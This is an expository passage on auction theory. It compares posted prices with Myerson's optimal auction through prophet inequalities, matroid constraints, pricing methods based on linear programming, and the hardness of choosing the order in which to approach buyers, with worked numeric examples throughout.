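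Greedy selection by virtual value has a guarantee of 1/k when bundles have at most k items. If the seller can find the right probabilities, fixing the prices in advance lowers this guarantee only to 1/(k + 1), a small difference when k is large.

Yan extended the result to p-independent families. Suppose the seller starts with any collection of buyers and serves them one at a time, in any order, until nobody else fits. In a p-independent family, the largest number of buyers the seller could end up serving is at most p times the smallest. A matroid is the case p = 1, because the seller always ends up serving the same number. If a tennis club sells court time to pairs of players and can't serve two pairs that share a player, p is 2, because serving one pair blocks at most two others that could have been served together.

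### When only one group can be served

Under general limits on which buyers can be served together, posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal auction's revenue, even if the seller chooses the best prices and the best order in which to offer them to buyers. The example that shows this uses a very simple limit.

Suppose a theatre can give one private showing to one club, and can admit any number of that club's members. There are kᵏ clubs with k members each. Each person's value for the showing is 1 with probability 1/k and otherwise 0. If k = 5, there are 3,125 clubs and 15,625 people.

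In Myerson's auction, everyone reports their value, the club with the most members reporting 1 wins, and each of those members pays 1. The probability that all five members of a particular club have a value of 1 is 1 in 3,125. With 3,125 clubs, the probability that this happens in at least one is 0.632, so the auction earns at least 5·0.632 = 3.16 on average. It actually earns 4.63, because when no club has five members with a value of 1, there is almost always one with four.

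A seller who posts prices can't identify that club before the first sale, which commits the theatre to the buyer's club. That sale brings in at most 1. At most four other members of the club are left, and each will pay a positive price with probability at most 1/5, so together they add at most 0.8 on average. No sequence of posted prices can therefore earn more than 1.8 on average, even if the seller adjusts the prices and the order of offers as the sale goes on. In general, the limit is 2 − 1/k.

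| Members per club | People in all | Myerson's auction | Best posted prices | Fraction of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 2.64 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 4.63 | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 9.63 | 1.90 | 0.20 |

The recipe does even worse than the best posted prices. With k = 5, Myerson's auction serves each person with probability 0.0003, so the recipe rarely offers the price of 1, and on average only 4.63 people get an offer and accept it. These people are almost always in different clubs, and the theatre can serve only the first, so the seller earns about 0.99. In Myerson's auction, the winners all come from one club, and the seller loses that coordination by making independent offers.

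Posted prices lose this revenue because the seller must commit to a club before learning what its other members would pay. None of the loss comes from computation. To choose the winners, the theatre only has to count the reports of 1 in each club and pick the club with the most, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for 15,625 people. The buyers all have the same distribution, so the theatre doesn't need to know anything complicated about them either.

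The example also shows that Yan's guarantee of 1/(p + 1) is close to the best possible. If the theatre admits people one at a time until nobody else fits, it may end up with as few as one person or as many as k, so the family of groups it can admit is k-independent. The recipe therefore guarantees 1/(k + 1) of the optimum, and for large k the best posted prices earn only about 2/k of it.

Chawla and colleagues used a slightly different version of the example, in which each person's value is k with probability 1/k and otherwise 1. Myerson's auction then earns at least 0.63·k² on average, while posted prices earn less than 3k. These bounds are nearly equal for k = 5, at 15.8 and 15, but the gap between them widens as k grows. In many pricing problems where values lie between 1 and h, a seller loses at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of h, but here the factor grows in proportion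 to h.

The number of buyers is n = k^(k+1), so k grows roughly as log n/log log n. The best posted prices can therefore fall short of the optimum by a factor of at least this order, Ω(log n/log log n). This factor grows without limit but very slowly, as the table shows. With 100 billion buyers, the seller still gets about a fifth of the optimum.

*Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (Zhang, 2026) traces the idea of mutually exclusive groups to a 2007 paper by Babaioff, Immorlica and Kleinberg, and proves that no downward-closed family is more than a constant factor worse than these groups. The theorem concerns someone who chooses the order in which to see random values and must accept or reject each one immediately. Applied to virtual values, it means that a seller who chooses the order of buyers and can adjust prices after each answer can always earn at least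 a constant times log log n/log n of the optimum.

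## Prices that work when buyers arrive in any order

The prices set from Myerson's winning probabilities have a guarantee only if the seller approaches buyers from the highest price down. Someone who sells tickets on a website can't choose who visits first, and the wrong order can be costly. Suppose buyer 1's value is exactly 10, and buyer 2's is 10,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. Myerson's auction sells to buyer 2 for 10,000 when it can and otherwise to buyer 1 for 10, which earns 109.90 on average. The winning probabilities give the same two prices. But if buyer 1 arrives first, that buyer takes the object and the seller earns only about 10.

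The seller would do better to ask buyer 1 for more than 10. Buyer 1 then declines, and the chance of selling to buyer 2 is worth 100 on average, whichever buyer arrives first. The theory of when to hold out like this comes from a problem about gambling.

### The gambler and the prophet

A gambler sees a series of random amounts of money, one at a time, and may keep one. The gambler knows the distribution of each amount in advance, but has to keep or refuse each before seeing the next. A prophet sees all the amounts first and takes the highest. In 1978, Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved that if the amounts are independent, a gambler who plays well gets at least half as much as the prophet on average. Results of this kind are called prophet inequalities.

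Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that the gambler only needs to fix one threshold t and keep the first amount above it. The threshold is the median of the highest amount, so at least one amount is above t half the time.

To see why this works, split every amount above t into two parts, t itself and the excess over t. The prophet takes one amount, so the prophet's average is at most

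t + (sum of the average excesses).

The gambler keeps something half the time, and the t part of what they keep is worth t/2 on average. The gambler also collects the excess of the amount they keep. Consider any one amount, say the fifth. The gambler is still free to take it if none of the first four was above t. That happens at least half the time, because half the time no amount at all is above t. It also has nothing to do with how large the fifth amount turns out to be, since the amounts are independent. So the gambler collects at least half of each average excess, and

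gambler's average ≥ t/2 + ½·(sum of the average excesses) ≥ ½·(prophet's average).

Nothing in this argument depends on the order of the amounts.

Kleinberg and Weinberg (2012), in *Matroid Prophet Inequalities*, instead set the threshold T at half the prophet's average. Let s be the chance that some amount reaches T. By the same reasoning, the gambler gets on average at least s·T plus (1 − s) times the sum of the average excesses over T. The prophet's average, 2T, is at most T plus that sum, so the sum is at least T. The gambler's average is then at least s·T + (1 − s)·T = T, whatever s is.

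No strategy can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's average. Suppose the first amount is 10 for certain and the second is 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. The prophet averages 19.90, while the gambler averages 10 whether he takes the first amount or waits for the second. If the second amount is larger and proportionally rarer, the gambler's share gets as close to half as one likes.

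In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling*, Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala (2026) suppose that each amount appears only with some fixed probability, and compare two such probabilities. They prove that no list of amounts is close to the gambler's worst case at both. If one probability is half the other, the gambler can get at least 0.513 of the prophet's average in at least one of the two cases.

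### From thresholds to prices

The seller can apply this result by treating each buyer's virtual value as a prize offered to the gambler. Average revenue equals the average virtual value of whoever buys. Myerson's auction for one object sells to the buyer with the highest virtual value, or to no one if all are negative, so its average revenue equals the prophet's average prize. The seller chooses t so that the highest virtual value exceeds t half the time, and charges each buyer φ⁻¹(t), the value at which that buyer's virtual value equals t. A buyer accepts this price exactly when their virtual value is at least t, so these prices earn on average at least half as much as Myerson's auction.

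If the highest virtual value is positive less than half the time, the seller sets t to zero and so charges each buyer their reserve price. The proof still works because the object then stays available at least half the time.

For buyers A and B, whose values are uniform on 0 to 100 and 0 to 200, t is 56.16. The prices are 78.08 for A and 128.08 for B. A declines with probability 0.781 and B with probability 0.640, so the probability that both decline is 0.5. The seller earns 53.08 on average if A comes first and 57.02 if B does, which is 82% and 88% of the optimal revenue of 64.58. With Kleinberg and Weinberg's threshold of 32.29, the prices are 66.15 for A and 116.15 for B, and the seller earns 54.60 on average if A comes first and 61.70 if B does.

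The worst order puts A first, because the seller receives the price of the first buyer willing to pay, and A's price is lower. Even someone who knew every buyer's value could not reduce the seller's revenue more than by sending buyers in increasing order of price. Chawla and colleagues define their guarantees for prices that work in any order using this worst case.

When distributions need ironing, many buyers can have a virtual value exactly equal to the threshold. In the ironing example, each of two bidders has a value of 10, 3 or 2, with ironed virtual values of 10, 1.11 and 1.11. The highest virtual value is 10 only 19% of the time, so its median, which is the threshold, is 1.11. If the seller accepts ties, the price is 2 and the first bidder always buys, for revenue of 2. If the seller rejects them, the price is 10 and average revenue is 1.90. Both revenues are more than half of the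 2.80 that Myerson's auction earns. Samuel-Cahn proved that at least one of the two versions always gives the gambler half of the prophet's average.

### Any pricing method is also a gambling strategy

Researchers had been using gamblers' thresholds to set prices since 2007. Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2019), in *From pricing to prophets, and back!*, proved the converse, that any method of setting posted prices gives a strategy for the gambler with the same guarantee. The result holds for any order of arrival and any limits on who can be served together.

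To turn a gambler's amounts into buyers for the proof, Correa and colleagues take any distribution of amounts and construct a buyer whose virtual value has exactly that distribution. If the buyer accepts a price with probability q, the average revenue is q times the price. It is also q times the buyer's average virtual value when they accept. The price must therefore equal the average of the top fraction q of the amounts.

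For example, if the amount is uniform from 0 to 100, the top fraction q of amounts averages 100 − 50q, so the buyer's value must be uniform from 50 to 100. Its virtual value is then 2v − 100, which is uniform from 0 to 100. The gambler's amount that is 1,000 one time in a hundred becomes a buyer who accepts any price p from 10 to 1,000 with probability 10/p. Hartline used nearly the same buyer, alongside one whose value is exactly 10, to show how much a common reserve price can lose. The seller in that example earned 19.90 on average by approaching the uncertain buyer first, but can earn at most 10 on average if the other buyer comes first, whatever the prices.

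The equivalence carries over limits as well as guarantees. When Correa and colleagues wrote, the best known limit for a seller of one object who chooses the order of the buyers was about 0.80 of the optimum, from an example by Blumrosen and Holenstein. Through the equivalence, a gambling result from the 1980s lowered it to about 0.745. The constructed buyers always have regular distributions, so irregular buyers don't make it any harder to guarantee a given fraction of the optimum.

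Correa and colleagues considered gamblers who use thresholds. According to *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026), a 2024 paper showed that every prophet inequality can be turned into posted prices.

### Prices that rise as places fill

With several places to fill, each sale uses up room that a later buyer might pay more for, so the right price depends on who has already bought. Kleinberg and Weinberg measure what a sale uses up by imagining a second sale:

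1. Draw fresh virtual values for all the buyers, counting negative ones as zero, and find the feasible set with the highest total.
2. Given the real buyers already served, keep the most valuable part of that set that still fits alongside them.
3. Work out how much that part would lose if the seller also served the next buyer.
4. Set the buyer's threshold to half of this loss, averaged over all possible fresh values.

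With one object, any sale costs the whole fresh set, so the threshold is half the average highest virtual value, as before.

Suppose a seller has two units and three buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 100. Serving the first buyer lowers the best total from a fresh set of virtual values, with negative ones counted as zero, by 30.21 on average. The threshold is half this loss, 15.10, and the price is 57.55, the value at which a buyer's virtual value equals the threshold. After one unit is sold, the loss rises to 41.67, the average of the higher of the other two buyers' fresh virtual values, and the price rises to 60.42. These prices earn 68.71 on average, compared with 71.88 for Myerson's auction.

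In a matroid, prices set this way earn at least half the optimum, whatever order the buyers arrive in. The proof compares the winners with the fresh set, which splits into two parts. The first part no longer fits alongside the winners, and the winners' thresholds add up to exactly half of its average value. The seller could have served the second part as well as the winners. Because a matroid has diminishing returns, the thresholds of the buyers in this part add up to at most half of their total value on average, so at least half of that value is excess over the thresholds. The seller collects at least that much excess from the real buyers, since every buyer whose virtual value reached their threshold was served. Together, the thresholds and the excess come to at least half of the fresh set's total value, and that total averages the same as the revenue of Myerson's auction.

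The order can even depend on what earlier buyers were willing to pay, as long as whoever chooses it doesn't know the values of later buyers. Learning the full order in advance doesn't improve the seller's guarantee, because posted prices for one object can't guarantee more than half of the optimal auction's expected revenue.

The guarantee of one half matches what Chawla and colleagues proved for matroids when the seller chooses the order of the buyers. When prices are fixed in advance and buyers arrive in any order, Chawla and colleagues could guarantee only a fraction that shrinks as the largest feasible set grows. Kleinberg and Weinberg avoid this loss by letting prices change during the sale, and left open whether fixed prices could do as well. For the intersection of p matroids, their method guarantees 1/(4p − 2) of the optimum. The tutoring agency's problem involves two matroids, so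 the guarantee is 1/6, compared with 1/3 if the seller chose the order.

For k identical units, Kleinberg and Weinberg cite a guarantee by Alaei of 1 − 1/√(k + 3), which holds for any order of buyers. The guarantee is 1/2 for one unit and reaches 0.9 for 97 units.

Adjusting prices during the sale helps even when all buyers have the same distribution, so that their order makes no difference. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026) compares a single threshold with one that the gambler adjusts along the way. For k units, the single threshold guarantees about the same fraction as Yan's prices, 0.96 for a hundred units. When k is large and there are far more buyers than units, adjusting the threshold raises the worst-case fraction to about 1 − (log k)/(8k), which is 0.994 at k = 100 if the formula is accurate there. The formula covers a broad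 class of distributions, but not ones that change with the number of buyers.

Outside matroids, the extra loss when the seller cannot choose the order can grow with the number of buyers, n. Zhang shows that, for general downward-closed limits, the worst-case loss factor grows as log n/log log n if the seller chooses the order and as log n if the order is random. It is larger still if an adversary chooses the order.

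### Who controls the order

With one object, the best guarantee depends on how the buyers come to be in line. These are the best fractions of the optimum known in late 2026, with the limits that no method can beat:

| Order of the buyers | Best guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The worst possible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.688 | 0.7235 |
| Chosen by the seller | 0.74500001 | 0.74544 |
| Irrelevant, because buyers have the same distribution | 0.74544 | 0.74544 |

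The limit in the last two rows dates from the 1980s, when Hill and Kertz studied a gambler whose amounts all have the same distribution. It is 1/β, where β ≈ 1.341 solves

∫₀¹ 1/(y·(1 − ln y) + β − 1) dy = 1.

A random order helps because the worst order doesn't always occur. If the buyer worth exactly 10 and the uncertain buyer are equally likely to come first, a seller who knows the order can earn 10 half the time and 19.90 the other half, for an average of 14.95, or 75% of the optimum. For many buyers, *Prophet Secretary and Matching* (2024) gives a guarantee of 0.688. Earlier methods used the same schedule of thresholds for every order, and such schedules can't guarantee more than 0.675. The new method exceeds that limit by treating the largest item separately. *Prophet Secretary for Matroids and XOS Valuations* (November 2026) still gives 0.688 as the best result for one object, and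 cites 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for matroids in random order.

Until recently, researchers didn't know whether choosing the order was better than a random order in the worst case. *Prophet Inequality* (2022) proved that it is slightly better. A gambler who chooses the order can guarantee 0.7258, while no gambler facing a random order can guarantee more than 0.7254, even one who learns the order in advance.

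Peng and Tang widened the gap in October 2026 with a guarantee of 0.74500001. Their method gives each amount a random arrival time and scores the amount by the probability that some other amount is higher, so an amount with a score of 0.1 is very likely to be the highest. The gambler takes the first amount whose score is below a limit. The limit rises over time as fewer amounts are left, so an amount that is too low early on may be good enough near the end.

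The goal is to take each amount, at every size, exactly 0.745 times as often as it is the highest, so that the gambler's average is 0.745 of the prophet's. Once the limits are set, this requirement determines the probability that each amount arrives at each moment. For some amounts, these probabilities may add up to more than 1, which is impossible because no amount can arrive more than once.

Peng and Tang therefore looked for a single rule for setting the limits that never requires too much, whatever the distributions are. Two simple rules work only up to 1 − 1/e. Peng and Tang did better by starting from the best schedule for identical distributions, which was already known. If amounts that rarely win must follow that schedule, the resulting rule guarantees 0.7389. This rule fails at higher fractions for some amounts that win often, so they adjusted it with a table of 69 whole numbers.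 A computer check with strict control of rounding errors then confirmed that the adjusted rule works at 0.74500001.

All these fractions describe the worst list of buyers. Finding the best order for a particular list is a separate and harder problem.

### One price for everyone

All the prices so far differ between buyers, which some buyers resent. Eden, Ezra and Feldman (2017), in *Pricing Social Goods*, cite studies in which many American consumers thought personal prices were illegal and an invasion of privacy. A single price avoids this problem and doesn't require buyers to arrive in a particular order, because whoever buys pays the same.

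For A and B, the best single price is 81.65. A accepts it 18% of the time and B 59% of the time, and at least one of them accepts exactly two thirds of the time. Average revenue is 54.43, or 84% of the optimum. This is slightly more than the personal prices, 78.08 for A and 128.08 for B, earn when A comes first.

Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, proved that the best single price for one object earns at least 1/2.62 (about 38%) of the optimal revenue if the buyers' values are independent and their distributions are regular. No better guarantee is possible. The worst case has very many different buyers, each with a tiny probability of buying. The same bound is tight when the comparison is with the best personal prices instead of Myerson's auction.

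Without regularity, a single price can earn far less than the optimal auction. Suppose there are five buyers. The first has a value of 10 with probability 1/10, the second a value of 100 with probability 1/100, and so on up to 100,000 with probability 1/100,000, and otherwise each value is 0. If the seller offers each buyer a price equal to their own high value, starting with the highest, average revenue is 4.99. The best single price earns about 1.11, because each of the five prices earns roughly 1 and the seller can use only one. With n buyers of this kind, a single price earns only about 1/n of the optimum.

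These distributions have gaps, so they aren't regular. A regular buyer who accepts a price of 1,000 one time in a thousand must accept a price of 10 at least 9% of the time. A low price therefore earns some revenue from regular buyers whom the seller would otherwise charge a high price.

The result also improves the guarantee for auctions such as eBay's, in which all bidders face the same reserve price. Hartline and Roughgarden proved a guarantee of 1/4 for these auctions, and Alaei and others later raised it to 1/e, or about 0.37. A second-price auction with a common reserve earns at least as much as a single price at the same level, so its guarantee is now 0.38. Jin and colleagues cite an example in which such an auction earns only 0.465 of the optimum, and they leave open where the true guarantee lies between 0.38 and 0.465.

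Eden and colleagues adapt the gambler's thresholds to goods that benefit people who don't buy them, such as a coffee machine in a shared office. A buyer may turn down a price they would otherwise accept, hoping that a coworker will pay instead. The seller therefore has to charge less than the threshold for the buyer to accept whenever their value is above it. Eden and colleagues prove that these prices earn at least 1/4 as much as the best way of selling to the buyers one after another.

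### Buyers who want one of several items

Prices that work in any order also solve the problem of selling to a buyer who wants one of several items and has a separate value for each, which Myerson's theory doesn't cover. In the hotel example, Chawla and colleagues replace each visitor with several imaginary bidders, one per room, and use Myerson's revenue from those bidders as an upper limit. The remaining step is to show that prices chosen for the imaginary bidders work on the real visitor.

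Suppose one visitor can choose between two rooms and has a value uniform on 0 to 100 for room a and, independently, on 0 to 200 for room b. The imaginary bidders are then A and B, and the seller charges 78.08 for room a and 128.08 for room b. If only one room is worth its price to the visitor, the visitor takes it, as the imaginary bidder would have. If both rooms are worth their prices, the imaginary bidder who arrived first would get a room, but the real visitor takes the room that gives the larger profit. A visitor with values of 95 and 130 takes room a, for a profit of 16.92 instead of the 1.92 from room b, and the seller receives the lower price.

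The visitor's choice therefore amounts to an order of the imaginary bidders that the seller can't control. But the guarantee covers the worst order, in which the seller always gets the lower price when both rooms are acceptable. In this example, the seller earns 56.42 on average, between the 53.08 and 57.02 that A and B would pay in the two orders. The upper limit is 64.58.

Jin and Lu (2026), in *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, point out that this step needs fixed prices. If the seller draws prices at random, a guarantee that holds on average over the prices for each fixed order isn't enough, because the visitor's choice depends on the prices drawn.

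With several visitors, Kleinberg and Weinberg offer each one a menu of the remaining rooms, with prices that depend on earlier sales. A visitor's choice now also affects later revenue, because some rooms are more useful to later visitors than others. So for each visitor, the proof orders the imaginary bidders by price plus the average revenue still to come after that sale, from lowest to highest. The seller does at least as well under the real visitor's choice as under this order. The matroid argument allows this order because the order depends only on what has already happened.

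The resulting prices earn at least half of the best revenue from the real visitors if the limits on service form a matroid. In the hotel, each visitor gets at most one room and each room at most one visitor, so the limits form two matroids and the guarantee is 1/6. Chawla and colleagues had guaranteed 1/6.75 for truthful prices in this case. Both results require each visitor's values for different rooms to be independent, which fails if, for example, a rich visitor would pay more for every room. Kleinberg and Weinberg also compare their prices only with mechanisms that don't use lotteries.

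A seller with several items can sometimes earn more by selling lotteries, which give the buyer a chance of an item at a lower price. Jin and Lu study a single buyer who wants one of several items. The seller chooses one threshold and prices each item at the value where its ironed virtual value reaches that threshold. These prices earn at least half as much as the best item prices, and Jin and Lu show that this fraction can't be improved. The prices also earn at least 1/3 as much as the best menu of lotteries, up from the 1/4 that Chawla, Malec and Sivan proved in 2010.

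The older proof showed that the prices earn at least half as much as Myerson's auction among the imaginary bidders, and that this auction earns at least half of an upper limit on what any menu of lotteries can earn. Neither bound can be improved by itself, but no buyer is the worst case for both. Jin and Lu compare the prices directly with the upper limit, using a threshold equal to a third of it. They prove that 1/3 is the best guarantee against that limit for prices of this kind, so a better guarantee would need a tighter limit.

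The exact fraction of the best lotteries' revenue that these prices guarantee is unknown, but it is between 1/3 and 1/2. The advantage of lotteries may be much smaller than this range implies, since in the known example with the largest gap they earn only about 14% more than the best item prices.

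## Computing good prices and a good order

With posted prices, the seller has little to compute during the sale but must find the prices and the order beforehand. Chawla and colleagues compare this to a database that takes a long time to build but answers each query quickly.

Computing posted prices in advance doesn't avoid the packing limit of about 8/k, which applies when buyers want bundles of k items and k is large. A fast method can still find prices with a guarantee not far from that limit.

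### Simulating the auction before the sale

Chawla and colleagues estimate each buyer's winning probability by running Myerson's auction many times on random values. With n buyers, the seller raises any estimate below 1/n² to 1/n² and increases the others slightly, so that almost certainly none is too low. A slightly high estimate gives a slightly low price, so the seller then looks for the best price at or above that price. When there are many buyers, the loss from sampling is negligible.

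The proof uses 36·n⁶·log n runs, or about 83 million for ten buyers. Most sales would need far fewer. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of buyer A's true winning probability of 0.3125 is typically off by about 0.005.

Chawla and colleagues assume that the seller has an algorithm for choosing the winners in each run. The seller doesn't have to solve this problem during the sale, but has to solve it millions of times beforehand, even when it is NP-hard.

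The seller could simulate a faster auction instead. When feasible sets must satisfy k matroid limits at once, choosing winners greedily by virtual value earns at least 1/k of the optimum. The argument about blocked buyers works for any truthful mechanism, so prices based on the greedy auction's winning probabilities earn at least 1/(k + 1) of what that auction earns. These prices therefore earn at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the optimum, or 1/110 for ten limits. Gupta and Nagarajan report that earlier polynomial-time methods for three or more limits also achieved only on the order of 1/k² of the optimum.

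### A linear program instead of an auction

Gupta and Nagarajan avoid this circularity by not simulating an auction. They write the seller's problem as a linear program, in which a computer chooses numbers that maximize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time if they can check the limits quickly.

The numbers to choose are the probabilities yᵢ(c) that the seller offers buyer i the price c. The program maximizes

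sum over all buyers i and prices c of c·Pr(vᵢ ≥ c)·yᵢ(c),

which would be the average revenue if the seller could always make the offers. There are two kinds of limits. Each buyer's probabilities add up to at most 1, because a buyer gets at most one offer. The resulting probabilities of sale must also respect the limits on service on average. For a matroid, this means that the probabilities for any group of buyers add up to at most the number of them that the seller can serve together. With several matroids, each one adds its own limits.

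The program's maximum is at least the revenue of Myerson's auction, because every truthful mechanism corresponds to a solution of the program with the same revenue. Averaged over the other buyers' values, a truthful mechanism amounts to offering each buyer a random price. If the program uses the same prices with the same probabilities, each buyer buys as often as in the mechanism and pays the same on average. These buying probabilities satisfy the program's limits because the mechanism always serves a feasible set.

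For buyers A and B, the program gives the same prices as the ex ante relaxation, 50 and 100. Its value is 75, while Myerson's auction earns 64.58. Gupta and Nagarajan note that adding constraints called Border's inequalities would close this gap, but there are exponentially many of them.

The program is easy to solve even when choosing the winners is NP-hard, because it allows fractional solutions. The seller still has to turn a fractional solution into real offers.

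### Turning averages into offers

A contention resolution scheme does this in two steps. The seller first picks each option independently, with a probability somewhat below the program's. The seller then drops some picks until the rest are feasible, using a rule that keeps each pick with at least some fixed probability. Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen introduced these schemes, and Gupta and Nagarajan applied them to prices.

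With k matroid constraints, the seller picks each offer with probability 1/(2k + 1) times the probability the program assigns to it. If the seller picks two prices for the same buyer, they keep only one. The seller then approaches the chosen buyers in a suitable order and skips anyone they can no longer serve.

Suppose the tutoring agency has four customers, whose values are all uniform on 0 to 100. Customer 1 wants a particular tutor, room and instrument. Customers 2, 3 and 4 each want a different one of those three things, along with two others that nobody else wants. The agency can therefore serve either customer 1 alone or any of the other three together. The program's solution is a price of 50 for every customer, and its value is 100. Myerson's auction earns 82.08 on average.

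There are three limits, so the agency makes each offer with probability 1/7. A customer who gets an offer accepts half the time, so each customer would buy with probability 1/14. If the agency approaches customer 1 last, the three items are still free with probability (13/14)³, or about 0.80. Average revenue is 13.57, above the guaranteed 7.14, which is 1/14 of the program's value.

That is a poor result for such a simple sale, since the agency would earn 78.13, or 95% of the optimum, if it skipped the random draw and offered 50 to all four customers in the same order. The draw protects against bad cases, such as when a customer would pay a very high price but the items they want are almost always gone by the time the seller reaches them. By making fewer offers, the seller keeps every customer's items free reasonably often.

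The proof adds up the ways in which an offer can fail. Let b be the scaling factor, 1/(2k + 1). The program's probabilities of sale for the buyers who want any one item add up to at most 1, so after scaling, another buyer has taken that item with probability at most b. With k items, the buyer is blocked with probability at most k·b. A second price for the same buyer displaces the offer with probability at most b/2. In total, an offer fails with probability at most b·(k + 1/2), which is exactly 1/2. The seller therefore earns at least b/2 of the program's value, or

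1/(4k + 2) of the optimum.

For general matroids, the bound k·b holds only on average over the buyers, and the order matters. The seller builds the order from the end. At least one buyer is blocked no more often than average when all the others come first, and the seller puts that buyer last. The seller then chooses the second-last buyer from those who remain in the same way, and so on.

Adamczyk and colleagues improved the guarantee to 1/(k + 1) by updating the program's solution during the sale. After each offer, the seller removes that offer from the solution. If the buyer accepts, the seller also reduces the rest of the solution until it fits the remaining room. For each limit, the solution is a mixture of sets of buyers that satisfy it, and adding the new buyer to one of these sets requires dropping at most one other buyer. Each accepted offer therefore reduces the rest of the solution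 by only a limited amount for each limit.

| Method | Guarantee for k limits | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate a greedy auction | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/12 | 1/110 |
| Linear program, scaled-down offers | 1/(4k + 2) | 1/14 | 1/42 |
| Linear program, revised after each offer | 1/(k + 1) | 1/4 | 1/11 |

Chawla and colleagues had already proved that the fraction in the last row is achievable, but they gave no fast way to find the prices. For large k, that fraction is within a factor of about eight of the packing limit.

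The method of Gupta and Nagarajan also covers sales that limit how many offers the seller can make, such as when there is time for only twenty phone calls. Myerson's auction doesn't involve such calls, so the guarantee is relative to the best revenue from posted prices under the same limit. The method also covers bandwidth on a tree-shaped network, provided that no customer needs more than the smallest link can carry. The guaranteed fraction there doesn't shrink as the network grows, but it works out from their figures to only about 1/67.

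### Working backwards from the last buyer

Prices that are guaranteed to earn some fraction of the revenue of Myerson's auction may not be the best prices the seller could post. Finding the best prices is a separate problem, and it is easy if the order of the buyers is already fixed.

Suppose the seller offers one object to B first and then to A. If B doesn't buy, the best price for A is 50, which earns 25 on average. Keeping the object is therefore worth 25, so the seller should sell to B only if B's virtual value is at least 25, which means charging B 112.50. The two prices together earn 63.28 on average, or 98% of the optimum.

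If A comes first, the seller can still earn 50 on average after A declines, by offering the object to B at a price of 100. A's price is therefore 75, and the seller earns only 56.25 on average.

The same method works for several identical units, except that the value of keeping a unit depends on how many are left. Suppose there are two units and three buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 100. The seller expects to earn 25 from one buyer with one unit left, 39.06 from two buyers with one unit left, and 50 from two buyers with two units left. Selling a unit to the first buyer therefore costs the seller 50 − 39.06 = 10.94 in expected later revenue, and the best first price is 55.47. The second buyer faces a price of 62.50 if the first buyer accepts and 50 otherwise. The last buyer faces a price of 50 if a unit remains. The expected revenue is 69.83, slightly more than the 68.71 from Kleinberg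 and Weinberg's thresholds and 97% of the revenue from Myerson's auction.

*Approximation Schemes for Sequential Posted Pricing in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Chakraborty, Even-Dar and colleagues, 2018) describes this calculation as a table with one entry for each combination of the number of buyers still to come and the number of units left. With 100 buyers, ten units and 50 possible prices, the calculation takes about 50,000 steps. The method slows down when the units differ, because the seller has to track which ones are gone. With 40 different items, there are about a trillion possible sets of remaining items.

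The best order is also easy to find if the prices are fixed, because the seller should make the offers from the highest price to the lowest, as in the recipe based on Myerson's winning probabilities.

### Why the best order is hard to find

Choosing prices and order together is hard because the best price for each buyer depends on who comes later. With one object, the seller can find the best order by solving the problem for every group of buyers, starting with the smallest groups. For each group, the seller considers each buyer as the first, uses the solution already found for the rest, and keeps the choice that earns the most. This works only for sales with few buyers, because each extra buyer doubles the number of groups.

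*On optimal ordering in the optimal stopping problem* (Agrawal, Sethuraman and Zhang, 2019) proves that finding the best order is NP-hard in general. In this problem, the gambler chooses the order in which to see the random amounts, sees them one at a time, and can keep one. The problem is NP-hard even if each amount has only three possible values, with the same lowest and highest values for all the amounts.

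The result carries over to prices. In the hard cases, all the amounts have the same average μ when they are positive, and the highest possible amount is 1. A gambler who takes any positive amount collects μ on average when he accepts, just as a seller who charges μ does when she sells. A gambler who waits for the highest amount collects 1, like a seller who charges 1. Each amount therefore corresponds to a buyer whose value is 0, μ or 1, and the seller has only two sensible prices for each buyer. Since high prices should come first, choosing the order means choosing which buyers get the high price.

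This choice can be hard because chances of refusal multiply. Suppose the two prices are 100 and 64, and a buyer who refuses 100 with probability a refuses 64 with probability a². Let C be the product of all the buyers' a's, and let w be the product for the buyers who get the low price. The high-price buyers then all refuse with probability C/w, and the low-price buyers all refuse with probability w². Average revenue is

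100·(1 − C/w) + 64·(C/w)·(1 − w²) = 100 − C·(36/w + 64·w).

C doesn't depend on the seller's choice, and the bracket is smallest when w is exactly 3/4. The best plan therefore gives the low price to a group whose a's multiply to 3/4, if there is one. Finding such a group is a form of the subset product problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list multiply to a given target. Agrawal and colleagues base their proof on this problem, which is NP-hard.

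Missing the target by a little lowers revenue only slightly. Suppose four buyers refuse the high price of 100 with probabilities 9/10, 5/6, 7/8 and 4/5. The first two probabilities multiply to 3/4, the target, and offering those two buyers the low price of 64 earns 49.60 on average. Offering the low price only to the fourth buyer, whose probability is 4/5, earns 49.50. Charging everyone 100 earns 47.50, and charging everyone 64 earns 46.36.

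Agrawal and colleagues give a simple method for finding the best order when each amount has only two possible values. Doubling the number of amounts roughly quadruples the computation. Sorting the amounts by their average or by how much they vary does not always give the best order, as Hill and Hordijk showed with examples in the 1980s.

The hardness is surprising because a similar problem, called Pandora's box, has an efficient solution. In that problem, a searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and, when they stop, can take the best prize from any box they opened. Weitzman showed in 1979 how to give each box a score that determines when to open it. The gambler and the seller can't go back to a prize or buyer they have passed over, and this small change makes the problem NP-hard.

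### Getting close to the best prices

Since small errors reduce revenue only slightly, a seller can look for an approximation scheme, a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the best revenue in polynomial time. In work that first appeared in 2010, Chakraborty and colleagues give one for k identical units, with one algorithm for large k and another for small k.

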